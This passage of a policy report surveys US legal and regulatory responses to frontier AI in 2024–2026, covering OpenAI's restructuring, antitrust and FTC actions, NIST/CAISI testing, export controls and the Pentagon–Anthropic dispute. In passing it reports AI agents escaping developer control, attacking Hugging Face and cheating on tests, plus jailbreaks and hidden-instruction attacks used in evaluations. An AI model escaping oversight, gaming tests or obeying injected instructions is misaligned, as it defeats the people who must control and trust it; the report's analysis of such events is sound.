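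The eight states' proposed condition is technically flawed because there is no accepted test for whether a model is aligned with human values. An order requiring OpenAI to "ensure" alignment would therefore work as a ban. A judge could more easily apply Florida's demand for independent guardrails, by naming an outside evaluator and specifying what it must check.

### Charity law and OpenAI's restructuring

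Safety advocates tried to influence OpenAI through charity law before anyone asked a judge to halt development. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to make advanced AI benefit humanity. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. State attorneys general supervise charitable assets, so those of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could challenge the plan.

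In January 2024, Public Citizen asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate OpenAI's nonprofit status. In April 2025, an open letter called *Not For Private Gain* urged California and Delaware to stop the restructuring. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees, law professors and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Dozens of California nonprofits and foundations petitioned Bonta separately. Some critics wanted to protect OpenAI's safety mission, while others cared more about the value of the charity's assets. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control.

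The states let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection with conditions, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. The main safety terms were these:

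- The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors.
- On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce risks, and can halt a model's release.
- OpenAI must give Delaware advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The committee's power to stop a release goes further than anything in SB 53, but it belongs to people inside OpenAI's own structure. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed. The terms do not set a level of risk at which the committee must act.

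The attorneys general can sue over a breach of charitable duties, and the commitments give them specific terms to enforce. The petitioners gained no such right. Under Delaware law, only sizeable shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, and its directors owe no duty to the public merely because the public stands to benefit.

Another limit is that a power to halt releases could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the models were still in internal testing. The committee could, however, have demanded stronger containment. The 2025 conditions may nevertheless help Bonta in his November 2026 suit, because they make it harder for OpenAI to argue that safety was purely voluntary.

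#### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024 to enforce its mission himself. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed the charity. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, but offered an early trial.

That trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk was also an awkward advocate for the mission, because he ran a competing AI company that would have gained from OpenAI's difficulties. The nonprofits' suit now names that company, which is part of SpaceX, as a defendant.

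### The antitrust suit and the request for an exemption

AI companies that slow development together also risk antitrust lawsuits. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they argue a joint slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable.

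The plaintiffs oppose rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, and they accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

An agreement among AI companies to hold back their models for safety's sake would face a sound antitrust objection. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

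The facts look weaker, because four executives agreeing in public that slower development would be better is not obviously a contract, and the reported exchange set no date, limit or penalty. The plaintiffs also cite a statement signed in July, but the senior employees of several labs who signed it were asking governments to act. The plaintiffs would have to show that a real agreement reduced what they received for their money, and OpenAI can present its September pause as its own response to an escape.

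Amodei's essay asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. However, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The scope matters because sharing a method for detecting rogue agents has little effect on competition, while agreeing on when to release the next model determines what customers can buy.

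The administration's response was hostile. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He said this was his personal opinion. He worried that regulation would keep out new competitors while the exemption let established companies stop competing with each other. President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". A senior US official was less hostile, saying enforcers needed to hear more before judging any safety collaboration, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

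Congress was another possible route. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators had tried to attach an antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill, which Republican leaders had also tried to use for preemption.

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable when the agreement is about pace. A slowdown would protect the current leading companies, and customers could not tell whether the companies were delaying a model for safety or to save money. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request "a ruse". They do not oppose all safety talks, and they propose a way to structure them until Washington provides better leadership.

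The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of what they want. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, they can already ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance and say whether it would sue. The Defense Production Act also gives participants an antitrust defense for certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. An agreement to slow down would still need the government's cooperation, which this administration has shown little sign of offering.

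A binding court order or statute would avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying a legal command instead of making a deal with its rivals. A settlement might not, because the Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) that settling a lawsuit does not make an agreement between competitors immune from antitrust law. If the nonprofits negotiated limits on development, they would be safer making a separate agreement with each company than a single agreement signed by all five.

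### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

The FTC is also investigating the companies under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which long predates AI and bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A false or misleading claim about a product's safety can be deceptive even if nobody has been hurt.

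The agency had confirmed the investigation by 30 September, according to Bot Mutiny, and on 14 October formally demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency also wanted information about safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic warned that the probe could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models.

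Unlike SB 53, Section 5 has no compute threshold or list of reportable incidents. The FTC can therefore ask about the Hugging Face attack without deciding whether the agents deceived OpenAI or increased catastrophic risk, but it has to connect the incident to consumers. Deception is probably the easier claim if a company told customers that its agents were under control while its own records showed otherwise. The statute fits less well when the danger is mainly to people who aren't customers, as with help making a biological weapon.

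The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It more often negotiates an order, which typically lasts 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A similar order could require an AI company to contain its agents and submit to outside assessments, and violating it could bring far larger penalties than SB 53's. The FTC would choose those terms company by company, and a later commission could enforce them weakly.

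### Documents, settlements and delay

Litigation has produced documents more reliably than any other result. Musk lost, but his case made public parts of Brockman's private journal and testimony from OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, about a memo that questioned Altman's honesty. That material showed far more about who controlled OpenAI than about how safe its models were. The newer suits seek safety records, and a separate public-records suit seeks the federal government's reviews of models. Companies will ask judges to keep the most sensitive evidence secret, so the plaintiffs may learn much more than the public.

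Settlements can produce rules. The clearest example so far is OpenAI's agreement with California and Delaware, which the states' attorneys general secured without a trial by using their power to challenge the company's restructuring. Both sides could bargain because OpenAI needed the restructuring to raise money and the states could delay it. The nonprofits have less to offer unless a judge lets their case reach discovery, when the companies must hand over evidence.

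By mid-November, none of these suits had led to a court order limiting a model's development. OpenAI's pauses followed its own safety failures. The threat of liability may have made the companies more cautious, but the antitrust suit makes it riskier for them to take precautions together.

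## NIST, CAISI and federal testing before release

A judge asked to halt a frontier model would need a way to measure its danger. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, is the federal agency that specializes in measurement. It has worked on standards since 1901, in fields from timekeeping to encryption, but it cannot make a company follow its AI guidance. In 2026 other parts of the government started using tests to influence which AI models companies release and who gets them, but the government has kept most of the rules secret.

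### Why companies and safety groups both favored NIST

Companies can send engineers to NIST's workshops and object to its drafts, but no law requires them to follow the final version. Safety groups wanted tests precise enough to use in later laws, and NIST had technical staff that most legislatures lack. Its process is also open to small organizations. It received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organizations before it finished its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023.

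The framework divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI risks and set policies.
- **Map:** work out what a system is for and whom it could harm.
- **Measure:** test the system and track its risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first and act on them, if necessary by switching the system off.

In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST wrote that developers should safely stop work on a system that presents catastrophic risks. It deliberately did not set a limit on acceptable risk, so two companies can follow the framework and accept very different levels of danger. A 2024 supplement on generative AI added more specific risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons.

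ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections an organization uses to run its AI work. An accredited outside body can certify that a company meets the requirements, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. The certificate covers the company's procedures, so a certified company could still release a dangerous model.

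### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A state can make use of these documents without writing technical rules of its own. Under SB 53, it works as follows:

1. NIST or an international body publishes a standard that nobody has to follow.
2. SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards.
3. The developer writes that it will, for example, run a particular NIST test before each release.
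4. SB 53 requires the developer to follow its published framework, so skipping the test could now cost it up to $1 million.

The third step is the weakest, because a developer can describe its approach to standards without promising to run any particular test.

Other laws reward companies for following a standard. Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defense if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI supplement or a similar framework. Colorado's original AI Act, which the legislature has since largely replaced, offered a defense to companies that corrected their violations and followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

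A legal defense for following a standard gives companies a strong reason to adopt it, but it can also protect a company that followed the right procedures and still caused harm. The defense also gives federal officials some influence over state law. The Texas defense depends on the most recent version of NIST's supplement, so if NIST rewrites the supplement, companies in Texas will have to do something different to qualify. Such changes can be political, as when the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called in July 2025 for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main framework.

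### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, calling for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations of AI systems". The order also required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that state laws later used. Two days after the signing, the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST that would develop tests for advanced models.

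President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty ended, but the institute survived because the Commerce Department had created it separately. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop reported that its main role looked more or less the same.

The center changed its name again after Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, according to the Commerce Department. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

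CAISI's leadership has been much less stable than its mission. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director, then replaced him with Chris Fall before Burns had finished joining, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Fall resigned three months later, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been the center's acting head since then.

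By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI had an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Rep. Trahan's office had put the figure at $15 million. Two former officials said the administration had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the center to change or soften its findings, while others think it could bring more money and influence.

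Several bills would establish CAISI in law, but Congress has not passed any of them, so a future commerce secretary could close it or give it a different job. NIST's AI framework has a firmer legal basis, because a 2020 law required the agency to write it.

### What CAISI has tested

CAISI needs developers' permission to test models they have not released. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company.

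Google, Microsoft and xAI reached testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the tests focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

The institute's early reports covered American models. In late 2024 it worked with its British counterpart to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) usually worked against Claude. OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%.

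Since CAISI got its current name in 2025, its most prominent reports have been about Chinese models. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) tested whether AI agents would follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents using American models. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

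CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at that time. Its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking abilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

To compare models that have taken different sets of tests, CAISI puts them on a single scale. NIST (2026) explains that a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In general,

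change in odds = 10^(gap in points ÷ 400).

If one model solves half of a set of tasks, a model 100 points higher has about 1.8 times the odds of solving each task and would solve about 64% of them. The scale helps track how far one country's models are behind another's. But a single overall score can hide a dangerous skill in one area, so the separate cyber result matters.

CAISI has a stake in how these comparisons turn out. Its mission, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes ensuring US "dominance" of international standards and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. This gives outsiders a good reason to repeat CAISI's measurements, although it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

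In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected, arguing that CAISI had played a leading role in publicly comparing Chinese and American models, according to his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). NIST published an assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, so the pause was not complete, but in November ABC News still described the center as having stopped publishing its research.

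### How Mythos led to the June testing order

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026 because it feared that attackers would use the model to hack systems before defenders could prepare. It gave access to companies including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco so they could test their own products first, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). By June, about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations, as it reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

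The government had no comparable way to control access to the model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting with financial executives, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models the way the government approves medicines.

Mythos was probably not the only cause of the order that followed. One of two sources for Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said officials had begun planning the reviews before Anthropic announced Mythos.

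The first version of the order would have let companies submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. According to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they supported the voluntary system, while Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks led a last-minute campaign against it. On 21 May, Trump put off signing the order, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead.

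He signed a weaker version on 2 June. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs agencies to set up two things. One is a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The other is a voluntary framework under which developers can:

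- ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30-day period ends when a developer releases the model to trusted partners, which could happen long before the public release or on the same day. Thirty days is the maximum, so the order would allow a review of only one day. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing.

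The order's biggest technical weakness is that it defines covered models only by their hacking abilities. The NSA could exclude a model with exceptional knowledge of biological weapons but ordinary hacking skills. CAISI also tests for biological and chemical risks, but the order lets the NSA decide which models are covered and mentions NIST only as an agency to consult. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order provides no dedicated funding and that developers can decline to take part.

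### The export-control directive of 12 June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on Anthropic by another route. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. The two systems use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

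On 12 June Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export license. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

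In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company had already spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups, but this testing before release had not settled whether the government would accept the model.

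Anthropic later published a fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's technique had led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that less capable models could find the same flaws and that all eight models it tested could reproduce the demonstration.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government has not published its own account. Officials also had reason to act quickly, because only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using a model with Mythos-level hacking skills, and officials could not be sure at first how far the technique would go. But if Anthropic's comparison is right, the government shut down a product used worldwide over something older models could already do.

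The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic said CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published that test, so the public has only Anthropic's account of the result.

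Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help them. It made these promises after an 18-day shutdown, so other developers may not see the June framework as entirely voluntary. They can legally refuse to take part, but they have seen that the Commerce Department can halt a release by sending a letter.

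### What is secret and why a watchdog sued

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline and then declined to publish it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed companies that week. A company outside the briefing would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear which trusted partners would get early access, or whether foreign governments could qualify.

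On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Complaint* (2026) calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The group had asked for the framework's text, the names of participating companies, the legal authority behind it, and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. It had also asked for the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order initiated.

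The group wanted the records quickly because developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the government could make many decisions under the framework before an ordinary records case ended. It also argued that Congress needed the information to decide whether to renew the legal protections companies rely on when sharing security information through GOLD EAGLE. Josh Becker, a California state senator, supported the group's request for a preliminary injunction, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

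The administration can make a good case for keeping the hacking tests secret, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train models to pass them. That reason doesn't justify hiding who takes part or how officials choose partners. An unnamed White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone.

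Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified tests or thresholds. If it wins, the public will learn how the reviews work but not necessarily how any model performed. The court does not appear to have ruled. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Who can check the tests and what follows a bad result

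| Test | Can outsiders repeat it? | Who sees the results? | What can the tester do about a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's published assessments of Chinese open-weight models | Partly; the models are public, but some of CAISI's tasks have been private | Everyone | Warn users |
| CAISI's tests under voluntary agreements | Usually not | The developer and officials, unless one of them publishes | Advise the developer |
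| The NSA's classified hacking test | No | Officials, who may share them with developers and researchers | Designate the model as covered |

Private test questions make results harder to check, but public ones can be unreliable because developers may train models on the answers. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST's platform will grade models on data that only it provides. AI agents can also cheat during a test, as OpenAI's did in July when they attacked Hugging Face in search of answers. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the questions secret but publish the methods, scores and margins of error, and let a second laboratory repeat the test under confidentiality. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise argues that the public should have verifiable evidence and not rely entirely on trust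 in institutions.

No public rule specifies what must happen after a bad result. Anthropic has proposed that developers and governments judge a jailbreak by four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the June technique would score low on the first criterion because older models could do the same things. A shared scale would make the response to a bad result easier to predict, but officials would still have to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model.

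They would also need a more suitable power than export controls. Those controls target foreigners, and they shut down Fable 5 completely only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. If it could have, criminals who were US citizens could have kept using the model. Export controls would also let American employees keep running a model that escaped during internal testing. The June order gives the NSA no authority to stop a release. In September, after AI agents began escaping their developers' control, Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary pact. By November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

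## Government purchasing rules

A government can also set conditions on the AI it buys by writing requirements into its contracts, which any company that wants the work must accept. Officials usually don't need a new statute, because procurement law already lets them choose suppliers and negotiate terms. The U.S. Supreme Court recognized this freedom in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940).

### How buying works as regulation

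Purchasing conditions can change how companies across a large part of the economy behave. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered federal contractors not to discriminate in employment, and the rule came to cover companies employing about a fifth of American workers. It lasted almost 60 years because successive presidents kept it. President Trump revoked it on 21 January 2025, without a vote in Congress.

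Purchasing conditions are easy to revoke and bind only companies that sell to the government. A developer can ignore them if it doesn't want the contract, or it can build a separate product for officials and leave the public version unchanged. Anthropic, for example, supplies national security agencies with a version of its model called Claude Gov.

The Constitution also limits what government buyers can do. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from losing their contracts in retaliation for speaking on public issues. Judges weigh that right against the government's interests as a buyer.

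### Federal AI purchasing rules from 2024 to 2026

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes most federal purchasing policy. In a March 2024 memorandum, it told agencies to stop using AI that affected people's rights or safety unless the AI met minimum standards for testing and monitoring. That autumn, it applied similar requirements to contracts in a second memorandum, M-24-18.

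M-24-18 began to apply to new solicitations on 23 March 2025, and the Trump administration replaced it on 3 April. The new memoranda still required testing and impact assessments for "high-impact" AI, but put more weight on buying American products and avoiding dependence on a single supplier.

| Federal rule | What a vendor must document | Can an agency measure compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden-era memoranda, 2024 | Information for testing and monitoring AI that affects rights or safety; serious incidents | Mostly, by testing the system on the agency's own task |
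| Trump administration memoranda, April 2025 | Similar information for "high-impact" AI; how the vendor handles government data | Mostly |
| Order on "woke AI", July 2025 | That its language models are truthful and ideologically neutral | Factual accuracy partly; neutrality has no accepted test |
| OMB guidance, December 2025 | Acceptable use policy, model or system card, user guide, and a way to report bad outputs | Yes, but only whether the documents exist |
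| General Services Administration draft, March 2026 | Which AI systems it uses, how it handles data, and any security incidents | Disclosures yes; neutrality no |

The general OMB memoranda of 2024 and 2025 classify AI by its use and have no compute threshold, so a simple program that scores benefit claims can face stricter requirements than a frontier model that drafts emails. The memoranda also exclude national security systems, so they do little about the most dangerous models or uses.

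Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, was the first of these rules to regulate the content of a model's output. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and do not favor ideological positions such as diversity, equity and inclusion. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor must pay for removing the model.

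An agency can test factual accuracy with questions that have settled answers. Neutrality is much harder to test. An evaluator could ask a model to argue both sides of a dispute and compare the results, but the score would depend on which disputes the evaluator chose and how they defined balance.

The budget office's December guidance reduced most of this to a documentation requirement. Leading developers already publish the documents it requires as a minimum, so complying takes them little extra work. An agency that wants more detail can ask for system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and the results of bias tests. These would help officials see how a vendor had shaped the model's answers, but officials would still have to decide whether the model was neutral.

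On 6 March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's catalog of pre-negotiated contracts, proposed much stronger terms. Its draft clause would let agencies use a vendor's AI for any lawful government purpose. It would also bar the AI from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Officials can easily see that a model has refused, but they may not be able to tell whether the cause was a deliberate policy, a side effect of training, or a misunderstanding of the request.

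The 2024 memoranda called for vendors to show what safeguards they had. The GSA draft would require vendors to remove some of their safeguards, as the Pentagon had already demanded of Anthropic.

### The terms the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed history of defense and intelligence agencies' use of Claude, which began in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could select and attack a target by itself.

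These limits existed only in the contract. Once Claude was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not see how the military used it, alter it or shut it off. The Pentagon had not treated the limits as a security problem. It had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Amodei, argued that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare.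 He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were at odds, since they implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential.

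Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal supply chain risk designation, dated 3 March, was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

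Losing the Pentagon's own business would have reduced Anthropic's revenue only slightly. The $200 million agreement averaged at most $25 million a quarter, and the company's quarterly revenue reached $17 billion later in the year. But many of its other customers were defense contractors that would have had to stop using Claude. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns.

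Purchasing rules normally make sellers add protections, but here the Pentagon used its power as a buyer to try to remove protections that Anthropic wanted to keep. Anthropic's limits would have restricted military uses of Claude that the law allowed, and the Pentagon objected to a private company setting such limits. Hegseth said other vendors had never raised such concerns.

### Two lawsuits under two statutes

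The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. Lawfare noted that no court had yet interpreted either law.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
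| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Exclusion upheld 2 to 1, 25 September |

The first rulings also differed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. Her order did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

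On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtained AI during a conflict. Anthropic therefore remained excluded under section 4713 while it was winning under the other statute.

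#### Why Anthropic won in San Francisco

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for protected speech. The main evidence was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found that officials had violated due process by punishing Anthropic without first giving it a chance to answer the accusations.

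Lin held that Congress wrote section 3252 to address covert sabotage, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It never explained why milder measures would not work, and the risk assessment came from Michael's office instead of the intelligence official named in the regulations. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

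She also found signs that national security was a pretext. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and its claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. Lin also said the Pentagon could choose another AI supplier. The ruling stopped the government from punishing Anthropic but didn't give the company a right to sell Claude on its own terms.

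#### Why Anthropic lost in Washington

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed.

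The majority rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused to accept an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. It rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then let it respond. Section 4713 allows officials to delay notice when there is an urgent national security need.

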